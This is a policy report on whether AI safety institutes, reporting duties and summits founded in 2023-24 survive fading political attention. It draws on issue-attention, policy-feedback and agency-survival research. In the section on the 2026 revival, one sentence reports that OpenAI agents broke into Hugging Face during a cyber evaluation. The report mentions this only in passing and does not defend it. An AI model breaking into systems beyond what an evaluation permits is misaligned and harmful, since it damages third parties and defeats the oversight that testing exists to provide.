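# Whether AI safety institutions outlast the political attention that created them

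## The attention of 2023 and the institutions it produced

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and advises officials on the results. Britain and the United States founded the first two in November 2023. Around the same time, governments began to hold international summits on AI safety and to ask developers for reports on their models and tests, occasionally by law but more often by agreement. Nearly all of these arrangements date from a period of about eighteen months in 2023 and 2024, when ministers, legislators and company executives described advanced AI as a danger that needed an early response. The tone in Washington and London changed at the start of 2025, but the alarm returned in 2026.

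Political scientists have long studied what happens to institutions created this way. Governments often set up a new public body during an attention window, a short period in which an issue is prominent enough for them to act on it. The body may gain staff, beneficiaries and allies who defend it after the window closes, which is one form of policy feedback, the effect of existing policies on later politics. Or the politicians who control it may close it, underfund it or give it a different purpose. The two best-known AI cases are Britain's AI Safety Institute (the UK institute) and the US Commerce Department's testing body of the same name (the US centre). The British government renamed the UK institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the US centre became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, in June 2025.

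### Why attention comes and goes

The classic account of how public attention rises and falls is *Up and down with ecology* (1972) by the American economist Anthony Downs. It describes a five-stage "issue-attention cycle", using the environmental movement of his day as the example. In the first, pre-problem stage, the problem already exists and worries some specialists, but the public takes little notice. A dramatic event then sets off the second stage, alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm, in which people suddenly see the problem and believe the country can solve it if it makes the effort. In the third, they realise that significant progress would require a great deal of money and sacrifices by groups that profit from the arrangements behind the problem. In the fourth, interest gradually declines as some people become discouraged, some avoid thinking about the problem and some get bored.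 By this time a newer problem has usually entered the second stage. In the fifth, post-problem stage, attention stays low for a long time, with occasional brief revivals of interest.

This last stage differs from the first because the agencies and programmes that governments created at the height of the enthusiasm now exist. Downs claimed that they "almost always persist" and often keep some effect after the public has moved on. This report tests that claim for AI. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which Congress created in 1964 for the War on Poverty and which was still operating when he wrote. President Nixon began dismantling the office in 1973, and Congress replaced it with a successor in 1975, which it abolished in 1981. The office outlasted the enthusiasm for fighting poverty by some years, so whether Downs was right about it depends on how long an institution must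 last to count as persisting.

Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested the idea on a much larger record. They coded 2,071 changes in the organisation of the US federal government between March 1933 and July 1982 as foundings, terminations or successions, in which one body replaces another in the same line of work. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade for such changes. In the five areas where they could compare the years before and after a peak, activity was on average 66 per cent higher afterwards, which fits Downs's view that a problem never quite returns to its earlier obscurity. But much of the later activity was the replacement of bodies founded in the rush. In commerce, successions made up 38 per cent of all changes in the 1930s and 76 per cent in the 1940s, and over the whole period they outnumbered terminations by 160 to 44. These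 are counts of events, not lifespans, so they cannot give the odds that any one agency survives. They do suggest that a body founded in a rush is more likely to be reorganised than abolished.

Peters and Hogwood also noticed that Downs left it unclear whether government acts before or after people realise how much they would have to give up to solve a problem. The order matters a lot, because an agency that already exists by then has employees and clients who can argue about those sacrifices. The AI institutions came early, before governments had asked developers to give up very much. Peters and Hogwood treated cycles driven by wars and energy crises separately, since such issues cannot fade while the events continue. In 2023 the alarm about AI rested largely on forecasts and demonstrations. By the summer of 2026 it rested on incidents, so Downs's pattern of boredom and decline may fit it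 less well.

Institutions may also affect the level of political attention. Gupta and Jenkins-Smith (2015), in their review of research on Downs, discuss the criticism that he neglected how new institutions can sustain attention. For example, an institute that publishes worrying test results may help produce the attention on which its own budget depends.

Downs explains why public attention rises and falls. The political scientist John Kingdon, in a 1984 book, asked why governments act when they do. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarise his answer as three separate streams, of problems, policy proposals and politics, with a policy window as an often fleeting chance to join them. In 2023 the three streams joined quickly. The problem stream included OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems,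 and a one-sentence statement in May, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Researchers and companies already had a policy proposal, which was to test models for dangerous capabilities. In politics, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, wanted his country to lead on the subject, and President Biden could act by executive order without waiting for Congress.

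Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows* lists several reasons why Kingdon's policy windows close: the problem seems fixed, the crisis passes, key people leave, or no single solution emerges. The first is a risk for anyone who wants lasting policy, because founding an institute may be enough to make the problem seem fixed.

### What governments founded

The main institutes, reporting duties and summits of the period differ greatly in what holds them up.

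| Institution | Date | Founder | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House voluntary commitments on testing and disclosure | July 2023 | Biden administration with seven AI companies | None; company promises |
| Hiroshima code of conduct for AI developers | October 2023 | G7 governments | None; voluntary code |
| Duty to report large training runs and test results to the US government | October 2023 | President Biden | Executive Order 14110, under powers in the Defense Production Act |
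| Bletchley Park summit | November 2023 | British government | None; joint declaration |
| UK institute | November 2023 | British government | Ministerial decision; no statute |
| US centre | November 2023 | Commerce Department, inside its standards agency, NIST | Departmental decision; no statute |
| European AI Office | January 2024 | European Commission | Commission decision, with later duties under the AI Act |
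| Japanese institute | February 2024 | Japanese government | Government decision; no statute |
| Singaporean institute | May 2024 | Singaporean government | Designation of an existing university centre |
| Seoul summit | May 2024 | British and South Korean governments | None; joint declaration |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | May 2024 | The Seoul hosts with 16 companies | None; company promises |
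| EU duties on general-purpose AI models | In force August 2024, applicable from August 2025 | European Parliament and Council | EU regulation (the AI Act) |
| Canadian institute | November 2024 | Canadian government | Government decision; no statute |
| South Korean institute | November 2024 | South Korean government | Government decision at founding |
| International Network of AI Safety Institutes | November 2024 | Nine governments and the European Union | Joint mission statement; no treaty |

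The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), lists nine further institutes that governments pledged at Seoul, including those of France, Germany, Italy and Australia. A pledge does not mean that an institute exists, however, and the nine also include Japan's, which had opened three months before the Seoul summit.

The last column matters most for the hypothesis. Only the EU's duties rest on a law that a legislature passed for the purpose. Biden's reporting duty relied on an older statute, and his successor could cancel it without new legislation. Most of the rest depended on the continued goodwill of whoever held office. Downs's example rested on an act of Congress, and Peters and Hogwood chose organisations as their unit of analysis partly because organisations "have laws which establish them". The older evidence on persistence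 therefore comes from cases with a firmer legal basis than most of the AI institutions of 2023 and 2024.

### How attention rose, fell and returned

The salience of AI, meaning its prominence as an issue, has changed differently among the public than among elites (officials, legislators and executives).

Legislators paid more attention to AI in both 2023 and 2024. The 2024 edition of Stanford HAI's AI Index counted 1,247 mentions of AI in legislative proceedings around the world in 2022 and 2,175 in 2023. The next edition counted 1,557 for 2023 and 1,889 for 2024, across 75 countries. The two editions disagree about 2023 by more than a quarter, so only the changes within each edition are of much use, and both are increases. Legislators were still interested in 2025, when 102 witnesses testified on AI, compared with 5 in 2017, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Industry's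 share of those witnesses rose from 13 to 37 per cent over the same period.

Elite attention to safety fell in 2025, but counts of this sort miss this because a speech about chip subsidies scores the same as one about dangerous models. The evidence for the fall is a cluster of decisions. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President Vance said that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". Axios reported that month that the Trump administration had not invited staff of the US centre to the summit and was preparing to dismiss probationary employees, who made up most of the centre. It also reported that Britain announced directly after the summit that it would drop "safety" from the name of the UK institute. Axios could not tell whether officials had picked out the US centre for its subject or because new staff are the easiest to fire. There is similar doubt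 about the whole episode, because a change of president alone could account for much of it, without any wider loss of interest of the sort Downs described.

Elite attention came back in two steps, first in the Trump administration and then in Congress. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, set off a contest inside the administration over how to control such systems. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes new talk in Congress of a more consistent regime to the muddled response to Mythos and growing awareness of cyber risk. By late June, members of the House had circulated a draft of a 269-page bill that, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*, would establish the US centre by law and give it $100 million a year. The draft came out days after President Trump signed an executive order on AI safety and cybersecurity.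 But an expert whom Transformer interviewed thought nothing might happen until "some scary thing" did.

In July, OpenAI agents undergoing a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. By September, Semafor was describing a growing consensus behind a bipartisan safety bill in the Senate, while Senator Bernie Sanders was preparing a more drastic bill to ban superintelligence. OpenAI itself was lobbying for mandatory national requirements, and IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* relays a report that the company contacted congressional offices on 9 September to urge action. On 22 October, governments and companies took websites offline because AI models had found critical flaws in the programming language PHP. Two days later, the British government promised the UK institute a further £120 million, as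 The Straits Times reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

The depth of the revival is harder to judge. *What Washington Says About AGI*, an analysis of legislators' statements, estimates that roughly 20 of the 535 members of Congress take artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of work) seriously. A single count can't show whether that number is rising or falling.

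Public concern about AI rose along with official attention in 2023, but stayed high as official attention declined. When the Pew Research Center asked Americans how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life, 38 per cent were more concerned than excited in December 2022 and 52 per cent in August 2023. In June 2025, four months after the Paris summit, the figure was 50 per cent.

By the autumn of 2026, public concern about AI was widespread on every available poll question. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that eight in ten American adults want the government to make it a priority to keep AI under human control. In the same survey, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64 per cent said AI was developing "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow". About three-quarters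 of Democrats said "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 per cent were concerned about a possible threat to human survival and 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll in which a third of respondents saw a high risk of human extinction. But few people want to stop the technology altogether. The 2,051 adults surveyed in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) mostly wanted it slowed, and most also thought the United States must develop it faster than China.

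These surveys each used a different question, and most asked it only once, so together they show that worry is high but not that it has risen. The headline of YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) does claim a rise. In the same poll, 53 per cent of Democrats but 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks very serious.

People can worry about AI without considering it the country's most important problem. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name that problem without prompting. In the Gallup (2026) results for January to July, the category "advancement of computers/technology" reached 1 per cent in April and rounded to zero in every other month, while government and poor leadership drew between 26 and 32 per cent. The running table in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* shows the category no higher than 1 per cent into the autumn, after the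 Hugging Face breach. The figure is probably too low, because Gallup has no separate heading for AI and someone afraid of losing a job to it may well be counted under unemployment. Still, Peters and Hogwood used this question to date the public peaks of their twelve policy areas, and by that measure AI has not had a public peak.

The attention that rose in 2023 and then lapsed was thus mainly that of elites. This makes the institutions vulnerable, because officials can withdraw their attention faster than a whole public can, as they did in February 2025. But a public that stays worried, even without ranking the issue highly, gives politicians support to draw on after an incident. The lull also lasted only a little over a year, from Paris to Mythos Preview, so it was a mild test of whether the institutions can survive neglect.

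### Four ways an institution can fail

Termination is the formal end of a body, a duty or a series of meetings. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI within hours of his inauguration in January 2025, according to the Federal Bar Association's *Developing or Using Artificial Intelligence*. The revocation removed the basis for the order's reporting duty.

Hollowing out an institution means keeping it in existence but taking away its money, staff, independence or output. In June 2026, according to Transformer, the administration stopped the US centre from publishing its assessments of models, although its staff kept testing them.

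In conversion, a government keeps an institution but gives it a different purpose. This is not necessarily bad. Peters and Hogwood cite the US Army Corps of Engineers, a builder of dams and waterways, which substantially changed its approach to the environment with hardly any change to its structure.

Drift is the hardest to see because nobody changes the rule. It accomplishes less because the world changes. Congress left the federal minimum wage at $7.25 an hour from 2009 into the 2020s while prices rose, so the law protected workers less each year. A requirement to report any model trained with more than a fixed amount of computation would drift in the same way if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less.

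Succession, in Peters and Hogwood's sense, does not belong on this list, because a new name or parent department may hide a conversion or may leave the institution's work unchanged.

### A scorecard for persistence

A body can fail in any of these ways and still formally exist, so one measure of survival is not enough. Seven measures are enough for the institutes, and those that apply can also be used for the reporting duties and summits.

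| Measure | What to compare with the founding |
|---|---|
| Existence | Whether the body, duty or meeting series still operates, under any name |
| Legal basis | What it would take to end it: a minister's signature, a vote, a new treaty |
| Money | Annual budget after inflation, and whether it recurs or comes as a single grant |
| Staff | Numbers, technical specialists among them, and turnover at the top |
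| Mandate | The risks that the body has instructions to examine |
| Independence | Who can remove its head, choose what it tests or block publication |
| Published output or influence | Evaluations in print, and decisions by developers or ministries that changed because of them |

Termination shows up in the first row and conversion in the fifth. Hollowing out can appear in money, staff, independence or output, often in one well before the others. Drift may appear only in the seventh row, as a slow loss of influence.

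Adding or averaging the rows would hide the differences between them. In mid-2026 the US centre had about $15 million for the year and some of the best technical staff in Washington, but Transformer judged it "sidelined", with little say in the decisions on Mythos.

The date of each measurement matters as much as its value. If a budget held steady through 2025, when few officials were interested in safety, somebody was probably defending it, or at least nobody thought it worth trying to cut. Money that arrived after July 2026, like Britain's extra £120 million, may be due entirely to the new alarm.

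## How a policy gains or loses defenders

Research on policy feedback largely concerns where an institution's defenders come from. The idea goes back to the American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who wrote in a 1935 book on the tariff that "new policies create a new politics". Under pressure from lobbyists, Congress had shielded certain industries from foreign competition. Those industries grew, and their owners came to Washington to ask for more protection.

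### How support builds up

*When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson 1993) draws research together into an account of how a policy gains defenders. A government provides a benefit, people organise and make plans around it, and their beliefs about what is normal change. By then, repeal is far harder than it would have been at the start.

A policy can create its own defenders by giving people money, legal authority or access to officials. After Congress made the pensions of Civil War veterans more generous, the veterans organised to demand further increases. A policy can also help organisers recruit. Lobbying normally suffers from free riders, since a veteran who doesn't join gets the same pension as one who pays dues. In Sweden the trade unions ran the unemployment funds, which gave workers a personal reason to join. The American Association of Retired Persons similarly attracted members by selling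 them insurance for what public health cover left out.

Once a policy is in place, people make decisions around it that they can't easily reverse. Under the American pension system, each generation of workers pays for the retirement of the one before. Replacing this with private saving would make current workers pay twice, once for their parents' retirement and once for their own. Pierson gives this as one reason President Reagan could not restructure public pensions. Britain had no mature scheme of that kind, and Margaret Thatcher was able to shift a good deal of pension provision to the private sector.

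The economist Brian Arthur identified four conditions that make a technology more likely to become locked in, and Pierson extends them to policy: high set-up costs, methods that improve with use, advantages in doing what others do, and a general expectation that others will stay. A testing regime for AI models could meet several of these conditions. If developers plan their releases around an institute's tests, and institutes in different countries agree on methods, each developer and institute loses something by leaving.

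The beliefs of officials and voters also change. Officials tend to respond to a new problem with a policy design they already know. Voters respond to a policy only if they notice its effect and can trace that effect to a decision by someone they can reward or punish. A cut in a monthly pension meets both conditions, but the main benefit of an AI safety institute meets neither, because it is an accident that does not happen.

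Pierson thought the evidence for policy feedback was thinnest for its effects on officials. He expected new administrative skills to matter mostly where the work is specialised and intrusive. Testing advanced models is both, so in an emergency ministers may come to depend on the few public employees who can do it. But ministers may be just as happy for those people to work in another agency.

Social Security, the American public pension, is the best-documented case of feedback on the public, and it struggled for support at first. Congress created the programme in 1935 and began collecting the payroll tax in 1937, but planned to start paying retirement benefits only in 1942. *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (Patashnik and Zelizer, 2013) describes how the programme was falling behind means-tested assistance, which paid out at once, in popularity. In 1939 Congress brought the first payments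 forward to 1940 and made them more generous. Advocates still feared for the programme's survival in the mid-1940s, and its position became secure only after further increases in 1950.

The political scientist Andrea Campbell found that as the programme's benefits grew, older Americans became the most politically active age group in the country. *The Study of Policy Development* (Pierson, 2005) notes that the effect was most striking among the less affluent. Political activity usually rises with income, so if pensioners had become more active merely because they were richer or better educated than earlier generations, the poorer ones should not stand out. The pension explains the pattern better, because poorer pensioners depend on it most. Politicians learned to respect this group. When the Reagan administration proposed cuts for early retirees in May 1981, the Senate rejected the idea within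 two weeks, by 96 votes to none.

Social Security sends money every month to a large part of the electorate, and it still needed about fifteen years and two rounds of amendments to build a constituency. The oldest AI institutes turned three in November 2026, and they pay hardly anyone except their staff and contractors. Campbell herself has complained that scholars of policy feedback mostly choose cases where it occurred. Her study is good evidence that a policy can build a constituency, but it can't show how often this happens.

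### Why one reform lasted and another eroded

Reforms that help the general public at the expense of organised groups are a closer comparison for AI safety. Eric Patashnik's book *Reforms at Risk* (2008) follows several of these after they passed, including the deregulation of American airlines in 1978 and the Tax Reform Act of 1986. Both were surprising defeats for well-organised interests. The airline reform lasted, but Congress later undid much of the tax reform.

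Until 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board, a federal agency, controlled which routes airlines could serve and what they could charge. Congress then passed a law that ended this control and included a sunset clause closing the board itself. *Policies for the Deregulated Airline Industry*, Kaplan's 1988 study for the Congressional Budget Office, describes far-reaching changes in the industry afterwards. Airlines reorganised their routes and management to compete on price, and many that could not adapt merged or went bankrupt. After a few years the companies with most reason to want the old system were gone or had changed, and there was no longer an agency to appeal to.

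The tax reform cut rates and removed many special deductions, but it left in place the congressional procedures lobbyists had used to get those deductions. George H. W. Bush, who had been vice president when the law passed, still pushed for new corporate tax breaks as president. Each new break was worth a lot to its recipients and cost the average taxpayer almost nothing. No one had built a business on the absence of loopholes the way airlines had built theirs on open competition. Nearly twenty years later, Pierson found only "scattered remnants" of the reform.

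The two laws therefore differed in what they did to opponents and in how much they made other people invest. Party control does not explain the outcome, since the Republicans kept the White House in 1988 and tax reform still eroded. But with so few reforms to compare, someone looking back can always find a difference that seems to explain the outcome.

The federal procurement reforms of the 1990s are a mixed case that makes the pattern a little more convincing. Kelman, who led the reforms, discusses Patashnik's verdict on them in *How to sustain reforms* (2008). They won over many career officials, brought in new technology vendors who supported them, and abolished a forum in which losing bidders had challenged contracts. But the old interest groups survived, including bid-protest lawyers, and Congress made procurement policy much as before. Patashnik was therefore less sure that these reforms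 would last than he was about the airline reforms.

The durable reform is not necessarily the better one, because a policy can build strong defences and still serve people badly. In *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?* (2014), Borenstein and Rose see little reason to second-guess airline deregulation, but the law professor Ganesh Sitaraman thinks it was a mistake. LPE Project's *Why Flying Is Miserable and Why It Doesn't Have to Be* summarises his complaints about opaque prices, abandoned smaller cities and repeated bailouts.

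Most of the AI institutions resemble the tax reform more than the airline reform. Governments added them to existing departments without closing any rival body to make room. People who disliked the US centre in 2023 kept their access to the Commerce Department and Congress afterwards. The institutions also asked developers for few changes that would be expensive to reverse.

### When defenders fail to appear

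Patashnik and Zelizer argue that feedback is far less automatic than the success of Social Security suggests. Sometimes a legislature gives each recipient too little to make them defend the programme. The Model Cities programme of the 1960s was meant to concentrate money on about a dozen distressed cities. To win votes, its sponsors extended eligibility to 227 congressional districts without increasing the total, so no district received enough to fight for, and the programme was merged into another funding stream a few years later. The AI institutes' money, by contrast, goes to a small number of specialists, who care a great deal but have few votes.

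A policy can lose defenders when its benefits arrive too late or when opponents persuade the beneficiaries that they are losing. In 1988 Congress added prescription drug cover to Medicare, the health programme for older Americans, and charged the richest recipients up to $800 extra. Opponents falsely claimed that everyone would pay the maximum. Support collapsed even among poorer pensioners, who stood to gain most, and Congress repealed the law about a year later. A narrow or partisan vote at the start is another warning sign, because the losing party has a reason to keep opposing the policy.

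Patashnik and Zelizer describe two other weaknesses that fit AI safety well. The first is being created in a crisis. Congress treated the Civilian Conservation Corps of 1933 as a temporary answer to youth unemployment and gave it only short-term funding and administration. When the Second World War absorbed the unemployed, the corps had no political base. In 2013 Patashnik and Zelizer expected opponents of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 US financial reform, to argue eventually that it belonged to a crisis long past. Critics can say the same of an institute founded in the excitement after ChatGPT. The second weakness is a lack of autonomy. The US housing department made little progress against residential segregation around 1970, despite support from the courts, partly because it was too exposed to political backlash. An AI safety institute inside a ministry is similarly exposed.

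Besides attracting only weak support, a policy can provoke active opposition. Jacobs and Weaver (2010), in *Policy Feedback and Policy Change*, argue that this negative, or self-undermining, feedback is probably very common and that scholars had neglected it. In later work they describe three ways it arises: organised groups discover losses they did not expect, politicians frighten voters about losses, or new alternatives make the existing policy look poor.

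A policy can create opponents as well as defenders. In the early 1970s Congress passed regulations that applied across many industries. Executives who had lobbied only for their own trade found they had common interests and founded or revived general business organisations such as the Business Roundtable. Civil War pensions mobilised veterans, but they also convinced middle-class reformers that public spending of this kind was corrupt, which held back other social programmes for decades. Patashnik, in *Limiting Policy Backlash*, treats backlash as something policies sometimes generate themselves. Writing about the 2010 health reform, Jacobs and Mettler add in *When and How New Policy Creates New Politics* that other political forces may offset a policy's political effects, so it can gain supporters without any visible change in overall opinion.

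An AI safety institute that publishes a damaging test result may turn a cooperative developer into an opponent. Private testing firms may offer officials a cheaper substitute for it. A preventive body can also lose support by succeeding, because a long period without accidents makes the risk look smaller and the money look wasted.

### Who gains and who pays

Feedback begins with how a policy distributes gains and losses. The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their benefits and costs fall on a few people or are spread over many. Concentrated stakes give people a reason to organise, while diffuse ones are too small for most people to act on.

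| | Costs concentrated on a few | Costs spread over many |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits concentrated on a few** | Interest-group politics: two organised sides fight or bargain | Client politics: the recipients organise and the payers hardly notice |
| **Benefits spread over many** | Entrepreneurial politics: an advocate has to rouse the public against organised opponents | Majoritarian politics: neither side organises much, and parties and public opinion decide |

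AI safety policy is mostly what Wilson called entrepreneurial politics. It makes nearly everyone a little safer, including people not yet born, while a few large developers bear the burden of tests, delays and disclosure. Such a policy can pass when a politician or campaigner, whom Wilson calls an entrepreneur, mobilises others while the public is paying attention. Afterwards the public turns to other matters, but the developers keep lobbying.

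The prediction is bleakest for reporting duties, which impose a definite cost on firms that know they must comply. These firms can push for outright repeal, but it is often easier to seek exemptions, delays and narrow definitions, as the banks did with Dodd-Frank. By September 2013 regulators had missed 61 per cent of the 280 rule-making deadlines that had passed under that law. However, once a developer has paid for a compliance team, it may prefer one familiar duty to the uncertainty of repeal or to a different rule in every state. The airlines adapted in this way, and Patashnik and Zelizer noted that the banks seemed to prefer a diluted law to no law.

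Institutes are harder to place on the grid. A voluntary test requires little of a developer and may bring it free expertise, an early warning about a dangerous flaw or some public credibility. To that extent developers are the institute's clients and, on the grid's logic, will tolerate or even defend it. They would probably become much less friendly if it gained the power to block a release. Institutes are therefore likely to face pressure towards conversion and hollowing out, since these preserve the parts that firms find useful.

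Summits cost little and give no group a large benefit, except perhaps prestige for the host government, so nobody has much reason to campaign for or against them. The series will probably continue while governments volunteer to host it, with an agenda that follows the host's interests. If several governments in a row were unwilling to host, the series could end without anyone defending it.

An incident can change who defends a policy. A company that has lost data to an AI system knows it was harmed, as do its insurers and customers. If such companies organise, safety policy gains beneficiaries with a large stake in it, and their support may outlast the news coverage.

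These are only expectations. Pierson doubted that any such grid could yield firm predictions, because one policy has many politically relevant features and its effects depend on parties and constitutions. He noted that Wilson and his predecessor Theodore Lowi had developed their schemes within American politics, where much of that background stays fixed. A grid designed for the United States may therefore work poorly in the European Union or South Korea.

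### A simple model of survival

A short calculation gives some idea of what defenders are worth. Let *a* be the chance that somebody with the necessary power tries to end an institution in a given year, and *s* the chance that such an attempt succeeds. The institution then survives the year with probability 1 − *a*·*s*, and it survives *t* years with probability

(1 − *a*·*s*)^*t*.

The values below are illustrative and do not come from data.

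| Yearly chance of attack (*a*) | Chance that an attack succeeds (*s*) | Survives one year | Survives ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 75% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 90% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 95% | 60% |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 95% | 60% |

If an institution is attacked every other year on average and each attack has a one-in-five chance of success, it has about a 35 per cent chance of lasting ten years. Defenders who halve each attack's chance of success raise this to about 60 per cent. Halving the number of attacks has the same effect, because the risk depends on the frequency of attacks multiplied by their chance of success. Obscurity can therefore protect an institution as effectively as a lobby can, and survival alone does not show which of the two was responsible.

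The one-year column applies to the lull of 2025. An institute with hardly any defenders (*s* = 0.5) survives a single bad year 75% of the time, and one with good defenders (*s* = 0.1) survives 95% of the time. Surviving one such year therefore raises the odds that an institute is well defended rather than hardly defended by a factor of only about 1.27. It would take several lean years to tell the two apart with any confidence.

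In the model, *a* and *s* stay constant, each year is independent of the last, and an institution faces at most one attack a year. Each attack either ends the institution or leaves it exactly as strong as before. Only termination counts as failure, so an institution that is hollowed out or converted to another purpose still counts as surviving.

Some of these assumptions are clearly wrong. A president who attacks an agency this year will probably do so again next year, perhaps with a better plan. The theory of feedback also implies that *s* should fall as an institution gathers supporters. If *s* starts at 0.2 and falls by a fifth each year, with *a* still at 0.5, ten-year survival rises from 35 to 63 per cent, and about three-fifths of the decade's terminations occur in the first three years. An institution would therefore gain most from protection in its early years.

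But a risk that declines with age does not prove that feedback is causing the decline. Suppose half of all institutions are untouchable (*s* = 0), the other half are weak (*s* = 0.4), and neither half ever gains a supporter. With *a* at 0.5, 10 per cent of all the institutions disappear in the first year. After ten years most of the weak ones have gone, and the yearly risk among the survivors is about 2 per cent. Someone who saw only the totals might conclude that institutions grow stronger with age. The starting risk of 10 per cent is also high compared with the estimate Patashnik and Zelizer cite for American spending programmes in their first decade, which is 1 per cent a year.

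### Entrenchment and its price

Founders can try to make an institution hard to change from the beginning, before it has a constituency. The sociologist Paul Starr, in *Entrenchment* (2019), treats such resistance to change as a general feature of societies, whether or not anyone planned it. *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (2015), by the law professors Daryl Levinson and Benjamin Sachs, distinguishes formal from functional entrenchment. Formal entrenchment makes change legally harder, for example by requiring a larger majority for repeal. Functional entrenchment leaves the rules alone and changes who is likely to win under them, perhaps by strengthening a friendly organisation or weakening a hostile one. Policy feedback is thus one source of functional entrenchment, and politicians sometimes produce it on purpose.

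A simple test of how well a law protects an institution is what happens if the legislature does nothing. An institution with a permanent statute continues to exist, and in the United States its opponents need both chambers of Congress and the president, and usually sixty votes in the Senate, to abolish it. If it depends on annual funding, though, it runs out of money unless its supporters win a vote every year. Most American agencies have permanent statutes but annual funding, so their existence is more secure than their budgets. Stopgap spending bills reduce the risk by carrying last year's amounts forward, but they rarely help a young agency grow.

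The draft House bill to establish the US centre by law would protect the centre's existence better than its budget, because such legislation normally authorises a sum and leaves the appropriations committees to decide each year how much of it to provide. In Britain a statute offers less protection, because a government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually repeal an Act if it is willing to spend parliamentary time on it. But ministers would have to defend closing the body in public, which they can largely avoid when it exists only by their decision.

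Legal barriers work poorly without people who will use them. The 2010 health reform created a board to restrain Medicare spending and required the health secretary to carry out its recommendations unless Congress passed an alternative. Industry groups and Republicans opposed the board, it had few strong supporters, and Congress abolished it in 2018 before it had met. Dodd-Frank created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and funded it through the Federal Reserve so that Congress could not cut off its money in the annual budget. This protected the bureau against a hostile Congress but not against its own acting director, who declined to request the next instalment in February 2025.

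There is also a serious case against entrenchment. Legislators make mistakes, probably more than usual when they write rules for a new technology, and a law that shields an institute from later governments does so whether or not the institute is any good. Pierson borrows the example of the QWERTY keyboard, which kept its place because it was already the standard, although its critics had devised more efficient layouts. An AI law could likewise commit a country to the tests and thresholds of 2023 long after developers had moved to newer methods. Voters who elect a government to change a policy also have some right to see it changed.

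The usual safeguard against permanent mistakes is a sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. But the law's supporters must then win its renewal, and the date may come when nobody is paying attention. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 expired in September 2025 during a budget dispute, although it had wide support in both parties. Congress revived it in November, but only temporarily. An obscure AI reporting duty might take longer to be revived.

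A review clause is milder. It requires officials to check at set intervals whether a law still works, but the law stays in force in the meantime. The EU's AI Act takes this approach, and also lets the European Commission adjust the computing threshold above which the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Review clauses seem the better default for AI, with sunset clauses for particular rules that are likely to date quickly. They only partly answer the objection, because a government content with an outdated law can read the review and change nothing.

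## How long public bodies and policies last

Two counts of American federal agencies seem to contradict each other. In one, about 85 per cent of the organisations still existed after fifty years. In the other, 59 per cent had gone, many of them while still young. The studies cover different spans of time, so it helps to turn each result into a yearly risk. If a body faces the same risk *r* of ending in every year, the share still alive after *t* years is *S* = (1 − *r*)^*t*, and therefore

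*r* = 1 − *S*^(1/*t*).

### Kaufman's survivors and Lewis's dead

Kaufman (1976), in *Are Government Organizations Immortal*, listed 175 organisations inside the federal executive departments in 1923, looked for them again in 1973, and found 148. The survival share is 148/175 = 0.846, and the yearly risk of an organisation ending is 1 − 0.846^(1/50) = 0.0033, or about one in 300. Businesses failed at a higher rate.

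*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) uses the *United States Government Manual*, an official directory with an appendix of abolished bodies, to identify 426 agencies founded between 1946 and 1997. Of these, 251 had ended by the end of 1997. (The paper gives this as 62 per cent, but 251 of 426 is 59 per cent.) The formula above doesn't suit these data because the agencies were founded in different years, and one founded in 1990 was tracked for only seven. It is better to divide the number of agencies that ended by the total years all the agencies existed, which gives 251/6,550 = 0.038, or 3.8 per cent a year. Treating every agency as if it dated from 1946 would give 1.7 per cent a year, less than half the true figure.

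In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis (2004) later cleaned the same data and removed the agencies that Congress or the president had meant to be temporary. That left 398 agencies, 227 of which had been terminated, and the rate hardly changed.

| Study | Calculation | Yearly risk | Share surviving ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | 1 − (148/175)^(1/50) | 0.3% | 97% |
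| Lewis | 251/6,550 | 3.8% | 68% |
| Carpenter and Lewis | 227/6,299 | 3.6% | 69% |

Lewis's rate is more than eleven times Kaufman's, and much of the gap comes from which agencies each of them counted. Kaufman compared two lists made fifty years apart. An agency founded in 1930 and closed in 1940 is on neither list, so its death doesn't count. A comparison of the federal government in 1945 and 1998 would likewise miss all 251 of Lewis's dead agencies. Many of Kaufman's organisations had also survived their early years by 1923. Lewis adds that Kaufman looked only at agencies inside executive departments, which may be safer than independent ones.

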